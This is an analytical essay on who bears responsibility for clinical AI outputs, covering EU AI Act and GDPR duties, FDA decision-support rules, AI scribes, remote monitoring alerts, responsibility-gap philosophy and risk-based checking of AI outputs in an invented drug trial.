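| High-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Uses on the Act's separate list (Annex III), such as emergency triage of patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Models already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older models can also cover units sold later, because it depends on when the manufacturer sold the first unit of a model. If the manufacturer sells one patch system in July 2028 and leaves the design unchanged, a private hospital could buy the same model in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26. A public hospital should plan for the 2030 deadline, unless its lawyers are sure that it is not a public authority. Any hospital can write the substance of both articles into its purchase contract now, which seems wiser than waiting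 for a date that may never apply to its equipment.

In December 2025, as part of a revision of device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act, where the high-risk rules apply in full, to Section B, where most requirements are left to each product's own law. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, medical devices would then no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific ones later. The amending regulation moved only machinery to Section B. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded in May 2026 that the broad exemption for medical devices would not happen, while Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), expected the argument to continue in the revision of device law.

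The manufacturer's obligations could still change without any such move. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it may accordingly limit certain articles of the Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore follow device law on oversight, while the hospital would still have to appoint competent people with authority.

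### Data protection and the clinical risk score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to all of these systems, whatever their risk class. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the law's basic principles, including accuracy, and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If a patient finds that his record lists a heart attack he never had, a hospital policy stating that "clinicians check all notes" would prove little. Logs showing when the cardiologist opened the draft and what she changed would be better evidence, as would regular comparisons of notes with recordings.

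Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the controller generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect. They also warn that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22.

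In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data, and argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the bank, which could not explain the score.

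We can test the same reasoning on the stroke score. Suppose a cardiologist sees all 1,000 of the clinic's patients with the score beside the notes. She examines each patient, asks about past bleeding and sometimes decides against the score. Article 22 probably does not apply here. She may still agree with the score in 95% of cases, but this would not prove that it makes the decisions, because a careful doctor will usually agree with an accurate score. Her disagreements are better evidence. If she never departs from the score, even when the notes plainly contradict it, the situation is close to the one in SCHUFA.

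Suppose the clinic, to save appointments, invites only the 80 patients with the highest scores, and the cardiologist reviews all 80. Nobody looks at the other 920, so what happens to them depends on the score alone. If they would otherwise have had an appointment, the hospital has a serious Article 22 problem, however careful the review of the 80 is. If the score is used only to offer an extra check on top of ordinary care, the effect on the 920 is much smaller and the article is less likely to apply.

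Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, if an outside company calculates a score and the hospital follows it almost automatically, the company may itself be making the decision, and a patient could demand an explanation from it. A contract clause calling the score "advisory" would not change this, since the court looked at what the bank did with the score.

The comparison is limited because the court was dealing with a loan and set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22, so hospitals should check the current text. Even so, the clinic can take some inexpensive precautions. It can let any patient ask for a clinician's review, which Article 22 already requires for automated decisions allowed by contract or consent. It can also have a cardiologist read a random sample of low-scoring patients' records.

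### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains four statutory conditions, and software that meets all of them is not a medical device. In short, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them.

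According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm. A traditional stroke score meets this condition easily because it adds points for factors such as age, diabetes and a previous stroke, and a cardiologist can redo the sum in a minute. A neural network that combines 300 items from the record is much harder to check. Its developer can describe the training data and accuracy in plain language, but that description doesn't explain to the cardiologist why a particular patient scored 82.

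The National Law Review notes that the FDA now considers how time-critical the decision is, and how automated the software is, when it judges whether independent review is possible. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the agency has moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review condition. Both changes make sense, because a clinician with two minutes to act cannot use an explanation that takes ten minutes to read. The FDA has relaxed its approach elsewhere and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, will not enforce its requirements against certain software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation. A clinician who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with, so she depends even more on a clear explanation of its basis.

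The heart patch fails the condition on signals, however clear its explanations are. The FDA treats any software that analyses an electrocardiogram to detect rhythm disturbances as a device, as it does software that interprets continuous glucose readings. Much remote monitoring will therefore stay under FDA regulation. Occasional measurements, such as blood pressure at a clinic visit, generally do not count as a pattern under this condition.

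Hospitals can easily misread this test, which concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A vendor can meet it even if no clinician ever opens the explanation. Software that passes is also not subject to the FDA's device controls, so the clinician's review matters more as a safeguard because no regulator has assessed the product. A hospital that buys such software should do its own testing and find out whether its clinicians have time to read the basis for a recommendation.

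### AI scribes

Other clinicians act on what an automated scribe writes, so its errors can harm patients even though, unlike a risk score, it recommends nothing. If a patient says he does not take aspirin and the note records that he does, the next doctor may prescribe on a false assumption.

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents from health services, governments and regulators that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly. The documents on scribes agree most clearly that a clinician must check the draft note, and they generally hold the clinician responsible for its accuracy. Few of them state how long a careful check should take or how clinics should protect the time for it. They also do not specify whether the clinician should check the note against memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's own account. Checking it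 against memory might take a minute, while listening to the recording takes as long as the consultation did.

Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction", in which everyone treats the text as a mere draft until the clinician signs it. This is useful because unchecked text stays out of the record and patients know who is in charge. But it becomes a way of shifting blame if the clinician has no real opportunity to check the text.

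The documents show that checking is necessary. The Australian safety commission warns that scribes can invent a diagnosis, leave out treatment steps or confuse "medication" with "mediation". A Welsh health board mentions scribes reversing "does" and "does not". An English health service centre tested several products and found errors in the summaries from all of them. It also found that regular updates made a supplier's accuracy vary over time, so a clinician who has learned a product's weaknesses may later be looking for the wrong ones.

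Atiku's findings call for some caution. One person did all the coding, and when he rechecked it against stricter definitions he removed 344 of 714 initial classifications. The study excluded advice from bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners because they do not regulate doctors, but some of that advice may deal with review time. A study of documents also cannot show what hospitals do in practice. The finding of a gap in official guidance is still credible, because anyone can check whether the 13 documents specify a review time in minutes.

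A cardiologist who sees 24 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each of the scribe's drafts needs 48 minutes a day for this. If the scribe saves her an hour of typing, she gains 12 minutes. If the hospital then uses that hour for three more appointments, she has to check the drafts during lunch or in the evening, or leave them unchecked.

Some guidance suggests better arrangements. Ontario's privacy commissioner expects the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to prevent its disclosure until somebody has. This is a stronger safeguard than a reminder because it does not depend on anyone's memory, although a clinician can still click "approve" without reading the text. Saskatchewan's checklist asks whether staff are available to write notes by hand when a patient refuses the recording. Without such staff, a refusal means extra work for the clinician, who then has a reason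 to discourage it.

Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, proposes that clinicians check, at a minimum, the medication list, the patient's problems, the plan and the key negatives, such as "no chest pain", before signing a note. This is a sensible start because errors there are the most likely to change treatment. But a short list directs attention to what the note contains, so the clinician should also consider whether the patient said anything that the note omits.

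A hospital's legal duties when it uses an AI scribe depend partly on how the software is classified. According to NHS England, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that summarises probably is. NHS Scotland would put summarising scribes at least in Class I, the lowest class, and often in Class II. The class would also matter under the EU's AI Act, because a Class I scribe would generally not be high-risk, so the hospital would have no Article 26 duty to support the people overseeing it. The GDPR's accuracy principle would still apply, so the hospital could not leave responsibility for accuracy entirely to the clinician.

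### Remote monitoring

A clinician using an automated scribe at least knows that a note is waiting, but a remote alert can arrive while she is asleep or on holiday. Ball, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Professionals' Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring*, interviewed 59 staff from nine British mental health organisations about phones and wearables that might warn of a psychotic relapse. All thought that receiving such information would bring a responsibility to respond. Several feared professional liability, and one imagined ending up in a coroner's court after missing an alert. Another asked who would be responsible if a clinician acted on an output that turned out to be wrong.

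The interviews show that, before they accept such a system, staff will want to know how they are expected to respond to the data. Almost all participants wanted clear organisational policies on this. Some preferred to look at the data when they chose instead of receiving automatic alerts. Ball and colleagues suggest this may be because knowing about a problem creates a duty to act. The participants were volunteers discussing example scenarios, so the interviews can't show how often alerts go unanswered.

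That preference is understandable, but individual clinicians should not have to settle the question. Monitoring can be an emergency service, with someone on duty to respond, or it can supply information for the next appointment. Either may be reasonable, but it is dangerous for the patient to believe that somebody is watching while the staff believe they are collecting data for later.

Suppose 300 of the cardiology clinic's patients wear a patch. At the false-alarm rate used earlier for the trial, the clinic would receive three or four false alarms a day, which one nurse could handle. Timing is the bigger problem. A clinic open 40 hours a week is closed for 128, so if alarms arrive evenly, about three quarters of them will come when nobody is there. Naming the patient's cardiologist as the responsible person would not get those alarms answered.

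Staff in the interviews suggested sending alerts to a duty worker, the clinician who already handles urgent calls that day. They also recommended response plans like the crisis plans that mental health teams write with patients, which set out in advance what the service will do if a particular thing happens. For the heart patch, a plan might look like this, with time limits that the hospital's cardiologists would have to set:

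| Event | Who responds first | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rhythm in clinic hours | Duty nurse | 10 minutes | Duty cardiologist |
| Dangerous rhythm at night or weekend | On-call cardiology doctor | 10 minutes | Monitoring desk sends an ambulance |
| More atrial fibrillation than last month | Patient's own cardiologist | 2 working days | Duty cardiologist |
| No data from the patch for 12 hours | Clinic technician | Next morning, including weekends | Duty nurse phones the patient |

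The hospital is accountable for staffing each shift. The manufacturer has to deliver the alert and state in its instructions how long delivery can take and what happens when the phone loses its connection. As in the trial, whoever confirms the alert is then responsible for the medical response. The patient needs a plain-language copy of the plan, including the instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain or fainting without waiting to hear from the hospital.

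The row about missing data covers a danger common to several kinds of monitoring. One interviewee described a team that visits a patient less often because the app reports that he is fine, and discovers two months later that things had been going wrong for weeks. A hospital should find out how often a system misses a deterioration before it cuts back ordinary contact because the system reports no problems.

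### How much should rest with the clinician

There is a good case for leaving final responsibility with the clinician, who can talk to the patient and learn things the software cannot detect. Staff in the interviews pointed out that a patient may have stayed indoors all week for a harmless reason, and that a team relying on the sensor alone might increase his medication needlessly. Holding one person accountable also gives the patient somebody to ask. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that the clinical expert should hold both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision. If the hospital or the manufacturer took over that accountability, a busy doctor might feel free to sign off on results without reading them.

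The argument depends on the pathologist having the authority in practice, and Gitau doubts that she often does. His example is software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. It may give a borderline cell a 52% chance of being the type that points to cancer yet display only the label, so the pathologist cannot question the uncertainty that the manufacturer has hidden. Time pressure makes her more likely to accept the label, and as the software takes over the routine cells, she may lose the practice she needs to recognise its mistakes. Gitau notes that the AI Act does not settle how the clinician, developer and institution should share responsibility when the diagnosis is wrong.

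Elsayed similarly notes that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of notes written by AI scribes, while vendors control the design and updates. Vendors are also much better placed to find rare faults. If one note in 500 contains a serious error, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day will see one about every 25 working days, too rarely to notice a pattern. A vendor whose product writes a million notes would have 2,000 such errors to study, if hospitals report them.

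In patient care, a doctor does not become less responsible when a hospital or manufacturer takes on more responsibility. A hospital's duty to provide two minutes for each note adds to the doctor's duty to use that time, and a manufacturer's duty to display uncertainty gives the doctor information to judge. The fear that clinicians will stop caring if others take on more wrongly assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount. How a court would divide compensation after harm is a separate question.

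The clinician should keep the final decision about her patient, including the duty to reject an output she has reason to doubt. The hospital should be responsible for providing the time, staffing and authority this requires, and the manufacturer for faults that a competent clinician could not have detected. If a hospital cannot say how many minutes its clinicians have for checking outputs, it should not count their signatures as a safety measure in its risk assessment of the system.

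## Testing whether the responsible person has real control

A clinician who has two minutes to check each note may still be unable to catch an error. To have control, she needs enough time, and she also has to see the error, understand it and be able to do something about it. If she can't, a rule or contract may still make her accountable, but it would be unfair to blame her. Philosophers use the term moral responsibility for what makes blame fair, and their arguments about machines suggest a test of whether a named person has the control her role implies.

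### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some of the harm done by learning machines, nobody is morally responsible. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide and had a choice of actions.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour, because this comes from examples or from experience in use.
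3. Often nobody can supervise the machine effectively either, because it works too fast or uses information that the operator lacks.
4. In such cases nobody has enough control, so it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

With ordinary machines, the instructions determine who is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because candles are not supposed to explode. But no manual can list everything a learning machine will do.

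One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the program diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, the error results from the programmer's sensible trade-off, and the local staff could not have checked the result. Requiring a specialist to confirm every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since clinics would use it because they have no specialist.

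The second step is weaker for most clinical software than for some of Matthias's other examples, such as lifts that keep learning from a building's traffic. A developer can freeze a clinical model before release, and a hospital can then measure its error rate. Matthias rightly replies that a known error rate does not rule out a particular error. But doctors also prescribe drugs knowing only how often the drugs cause harm, and we still hold them responsible for the decision to prescribe. People can likewise be responsible for deciding to use a system even if nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake it made.

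### Replies to the argument

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) test the main replies on an invented case. A radiologist suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI model with a better record than hers classifies it as benign, and nobody can explain how it reached that result. She defers to the model and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

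Some philosophers would say that there is no blame left to assign here. If the model had passed its tests and doctors generally accepted its use, the radiologist met the standard of care and did nothing wrong. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reports a related argument by Daniel Tigard that it is a mistake to demand a target for blame if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting one. Lang and colleagues object that the first argument assumes that meeting the standard of care is morally enough. In practice, somebody still has to explain the death to the family and try to prevent another one, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

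Another reply is that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. A hospital that uses a program to allocate scarce treatments by lottery is as responsible for the allocation as if it had drawn the lots by hand. This argument is convincing when the program carries out a decision someone has already made. It is less convincing for the radiologist, because she used the model to help her decide, and the people who built, tested and bought it also contributed to the outcome.

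Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior figure could sign a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. They argue that informed consent distinguishes this from scapegoating. The idea could work for a drug company's chief medical officer, who can turn down the post or halt the project, but it works badly for a nurse whose employer adds oversight of an AI system to her job description, since she may be unable to refuse. Even when someone agrees willingly, the agreement only settles who will answer for an error and doesn't help that person catch it.

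Lang and colleagues prefer to share the responsibility among those who build, buy and use an opaque tool. These people know that the tool will make some errors they cannot foresee or explain, so they should take responsibility for the consequences even though nobody is to blame for a particular error. Developers would try to anticipate errors and prevent repetitions. Hospitals and clinicians would explain the tool's use to patients and make amends for harm. This is the most useful of the replies because it gives each party tasks. But developers can decline to take theirs on, so a hospital would do better to write these tasks into the purchase contract.

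### Tracking and tracing

The replies make it plausible that people are responsible for choosing and running a system, but they do not specify what control over it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses this question. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people felt that having a human somewhere in the process was not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes part without having control. The paper sets two conditions, and a system must meet both.

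Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A heart-rhythm model could make a similar mistake if it learned to recognise the type of recorder that one hospital gives to its sickest patients. It would perform well there until the hospital bought new recorders. One way to test tracking is therefore to change something that should matter, such as the rhythm, and see whether the output changes, then change something that should not matter, such as the recorder, and see whether the output stays the same.

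The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. In the invented trial of the heart drug, the sponsor wants an accurate total of the time each participant spends in atrial fibrillation, while the investigator wants to hear at once about dangerous rhythms. A patch that uploads perfect recordings once a night would meet the sponsor's need but would not alert the investigator immediately. Changes outside the software can sometimes improve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. If a rhythm model misreads traces from people with pacemakers, the clinic can give those patients a different monitor.

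Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one has both kinds of understanding. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

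This could easily happen in the invented trial. The service provider's engineers might know that the language model often leaves out dizziness when it drafts adverse-event entries, but think that accuracy is the investigator's job. The investigator knows that she is responsible for the entries, but nobody has told her about the omissions. The engineers could tell her in a short email.

Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Likewise, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. An investigator who never asks how urgent alerts will reach her is partly responsible if one doesn't arrive. If she asks and the vendor gives her a false answer, the vendor bears that responsibility instead.

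### Diffusion and the moral crumple zone

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) define diffusion of responsibility as a situation in which several people could be responsible and it is uncertain who is. One well-known result, which psychologists call the bystander effect, is that nobody feels responsible enough to act. Bleher and Braun's example is a "digital tumour board", a program that scores treatment options for breast cancer to support the specialists who normally discuss them. If a bad recommendation harms a patient, those who could be responsible include the developers, the company that supplied the program, the hospital and the doctors.

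Bleher and Braun argue that responsibility gaps result from badly managed diffusion of responsibility and are not inevitable with AI. They are right about the case of the investigator and the dizziness, where better communication would have been enough. Their argument is less convincing for the rural lung-cancer program, since dividing the duties more clearly would not give the clinic a pathologist.

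Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators, and managers had ignored problems with a filter for weeks.

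On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation returned control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

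Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. She objects to explanations that stop there and overlook the designers, managers and regulators who made those mistakes likely. In her medical counterexample, a 1980s radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault that its operators could not see. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. She chose a few famous cases and relied largely on American press coverage, so her work shows how such blame arises but not how often.

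### Meaningful control in health care

In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) systematically reviewed 42 records published between 2016 and 2021 and found no clear account of meaningful human control in writing about health. Of these records, 28 devoted only one or two paragraphs to the concept, and only 8 mentioned tracking or tracing. Clinicians were named most often as the people who exercise control, with 25 mentions compared with 5 for patients. Most passages did not address who should check whether control exists. The search ended in September 2021, so later work may be more precise.

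Hille and colleagues propose separating three activities. Enabling control means creating the conditions for it, which is mainly work for designers, lawmakers and institutions. Exercising control means monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. Evaluating control means checking whether the person in charge could really have intervened. For the heart patch, the manufacturer might enable control by displaying the trace behind each alert, the cardiologist would exercise it, and a safety officer might evaluate it by checking whether the cardiologist had time to open the traces. Without evaluation, a hospital could still believe its staff had control months after they lost it because their workload doubled.

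They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which an organisation uses the label "meaningful human control" to justify a system without asking whether using the system is acceptable. A cardiologist might have full control over a program that ranks patients by their ability to pay, but this would not make the ranking fair.

### The five questions

None of these works sets out a simple checklist, but together they support five questions about a named overseer.

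| Question | Evidence to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information: can she see what she would need to notice the error? | Access to the source record; a list of known faults | Matthias: knowing the facts. Elish: the hidden water level |
| Competence: could she recognise the error? | Training on this system; recent practice at the task | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing |
| Time: could she find it before it does harm? | Measured checking time; the number of outputs per day | Matthias: machines too fast to supervise |
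| Authority: can she reject the output, and does the system then change course? | A written power to stop it; a log of past overrides | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking |
| Alternative: is there something safe she can do instead? | A working fallback that staff have tried | Matthias: a choice of actions |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cover much of the same ground. Their framework for human oversight includes knowledge and skills, transparency, time and resources, clear responsibilities and the ability to intervene. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Whether there is a workable alternative should be a separate question, because the power to switch off a monitor is of little use on a ward with no spare monitor and no nurse free to sit with the patient.

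The questions work best when we ask them about a particular kind of error. A cardiologist may be able to notice that a note lists the wrong drug but not that a risk score is 5% too high. If the answer to any of the questions is "no", it is normally unfair to blame her for that error, unless she caused the "no" herself, for example by skipping the training. We then ask the same questions about whoever could have turned the "no" into a "yes", such as the manager who set her workload.

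### An investigator endorsing sensor values

Suppose each of the 40 participants at one hospital in the invented trial wears a patch for 90 days, and the software reports the share of each day spent in atrial fibrillation. At the end, the investigator is asked on screen to confirm that all 3,600 values are accurate.

She cannot tell whether a figure such as 4.2% is correct by looking at it. She would have to read the trace, which at half an hour for each day of recording would take 1,800 hours, or 45 full working weeks. Giving her a week to sign instead of a day would therefore make no difference. If the protocol hides the totals from investigators, she may not even see the values she is endorsing. She lacks both the information and the time to find a calculation error, so it would be unfair to blame her for one.

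She is well placed to find other errors. Her staff know who received which patch, when it fell off and whether two participants from the same household swapped patches by mistake. The statement on the screen should therefore cover the participants' identities, the dates and the explanations for missing days. The sponsor, which is already responsible for the patch software, could have cardiologists compare a random sample of days with the traces. She would also need a way to dispute a single value without delaying the other 3,599.

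### A statistician signing AI-written code

The company's statistician has to approve a 6,000-line program, written by an AI agent, that computes the trial's result. She is in a much stronger position than the investigator because she can read and test the finished program like any other fixed rule. She can do this even though the code is machine-generated, which worries Matthias because such code comes between programmers and their product.

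If the program counted every day without a patch as a day without atrial fibrillation, it could make a useless drug appear to work. For example, participants in both groups might spend 20% of their time in atrial fibrillation, but those taking the drug might wear the patch on only 80% of days because the drug irritates their skin, compared with 95% in the placebo group. The program would then report 16% for the drug and 19% for the placebo. The code would run without an error message, and both figures would look plausible.

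A competent statistician who knows the analysis plan can find this fault by reading the relevant lines or by running the program on a few made-up participants with missing days. The answer to all five questions is yes if she has two weeks, has the power to delay the analysis, and can write her own program for the main result as an alternative. If she has all this and signs after ten minutes, she is responsible for the error. The company is responsible if it gives her the code at four o'clock and submits the result at five regardless of her opinion.

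Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) point out in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that research ethics treats honest mistakes differently from deliberate or reckless ones. Because an AI system has no intentions, people could describe all of its mistakes as honest errors. This would not excuse the statistician, who chose to sign code she had not read. That choice could be reckless even if the faulty line was an accident.

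The answer would be different if the program sent each participant's notes to a language model while it ran. She could read every line of the program and still not know how the model would classify a particular note. Her signature could then cover the code and the tests of the model, but not each classification.

### A patient supervising automated insulin delivery

A woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. A program reads the sensor every few minutes and adjusts the insulin dose. Too much insulin can lower her blood sugar until she becomes confused or unconscious.

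At three in the morning, the sensor wrongly reports high glucose and the pump gives her extra insulin. She is asleep, and no alarm sounds because the alarm relies on the same faulty sensor. She has full authority over the pump and keeps an insulin pen in the kitchen, but neither helps her because she doesn't know anything is wrong. The Therac-25 operators were in much the same position. The people responsible are those who could have limited the danger beforehand, such as a manufacturer that could have capped the insulin given overnight based on one sensor.

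If the same fault occurs at three in the afternoon, she may be able to respond. She feels shaky, which her clinic has taught her is a sign of low blood sugar, but the screen shows a high reading. She can check with a finger-prick test, pause the pump and eat something sweet. The answer to every question is now yes, and she has some responsibility for acting. Twenty minutes later, some answers may be no, because low blood sugar impairs thinking. As on Flight 447, the system relies on a person just when that person is least able to help. A careful clinic would therefore also teach her family or colleagues what to do.

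When she chose the pump, she accepted the risk that sensors sometimes fail, if somebody explained it to her properly. But accepting that risk is different from agreeing to take the blame for a design fault, and the "blank check" argument gives no reason to treat them as the same. Unlike a senior officer, she gains no prestige from the arrangement, and refusing the pump might leave her with worse control of her diabetes.

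### Where the test gives no clear verdict

The questions are yes-or-no, but time and competence are matters of degree. Ten seconds is too little time to check a clinical note, and ten minutes is probably enough. For times in between, the only way to learn how many errors people find is to test the review itself.

The test can also show that someone had control without showing that she did anything wrong. The radiologist who deferred to the AI model had the scan, the training, enough time and the authority to recommend a biopsy. Whether she was at fault depends on what she should have done with that control. Suppose that when she suspects cancer and the model reports none, the model is right in 80 of every 100 cases. She can then reasonably believe the model, but 20 of those 100 patients have cancer, and a one-in-five chance would usually justify a biopsy. So she should have recommended one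 even though she thought the model was probably right. If only 1 in 1,000 of those patients had cancer, most people would excuse her. At some rates in between, people would disagree about whether she was at fault.

It is also hard to judge people who weakened their own control for understandable reasons. Suppose the woman with the insulin pump switched off its night alarm, and the next week she slept through a dangerous fall in blood sugar that the sensor had measured correctly. Like the drunk driver, she gave up control in advance. But if false alarms had woken her five times a night for a month, many people would have done the same. How responsible she is then depends largely on whether she told the clinic about the false alarms and what the clinic did about them.

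## Deciding which outputs a person must check

A reviewer who has the time, skill and authority to check any single output may still be unable to check them all. In the invented trial, reading the 20,000 drafted adverse-event entries would take 667 hours. If all 400 participants wear a patch for 90 days, reading every trace would take another 18,000 hours. The sponsor has to choose which outputs people will check, and a good choice depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm its errors do and whether a reviewer would notice them.

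### Grading outputs by risk

The FDA's draft guidance for sponsors, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), grades an AI model's risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts in a decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious and how probable the harm from a wrong decision would be.

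In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who will go home instead. The model's influence is high because only its output determines who goes home, and the consequence of an error is high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model is therefore high risk. In another example, an AI system checks images of drug vials for the right volume. The consequence of an error is again high because a wrong volume could cause a dosing error. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the FDA grades the risk as medium.

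Counting human checks in this way can become circular. A sponsor may argue that its language model is low risk because hospital staff approve every entry, and later that staff can stop approving entries because the model is low risk. To avoid this, the sponsor should first grade the model's risk as if nobody checked its output, then choose the checks, and grade the risk again before dropping any of them. A check lowers the model's influence only if staff read what they approve. If they approve every draft unread, the model's output determines what enters the database, much as the credit score determined the loan decisions in the SCHUFA case.

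The FDA's scheme is not binding. It was still a draft in mid-2026, when Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the pace of the agency's AI plans was uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer had left.

The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI distinguishes high patient risk from high regulatory impact, which means a substantial effect on a regulator's decision. In the invented trial, a missed alert endangers one participant, while a miscalculated endpoint harms nobody in the trial but could lead a regulator to approve a useless drug. In January 2026, the agency and the FDA jointly issued *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. Its ten principles include oversight in proportion to the risk and tests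 of the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. A sponsor that relies on a reviewer to lower the risk should therefore test the reviewer and the model together.

Experts convened by the Duke Clinical Research Institute sorted uses of AI in trials into three tiers. The lowest covers drafting and summarising documents, the middle covers tools that inform a trial's operations or analyses, and the highest covers anything that directly affects endpoints, causal conclusions or decisions about patients. These tiers are easy to misapply. The invented trial's language model drafts text, which seems to belong in the lowest tier, but the text is the trial's safety data. A sponsor should grade an output by the decision it feeds into rather than the type of task the software performs.

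### A comparison with drug factories

None of these documents states how many outputs a person should check. The European Union has drafted more specific rules on human review, but they would cover only drug manufacturing, not trial data or patient care. Draft Annex 22 to its good manufacturing practice guidelines would apply to AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari discussed it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

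The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person is responsible for the decision. The manufacturer must then state this responsibility in the description of the model's use, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual job. For a critical use with little testing, that person may have to review every output. A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To meet the same standard, a trial sponsor would first have to measure how many errors hospital staff make when they write adverse-event entries themselves.

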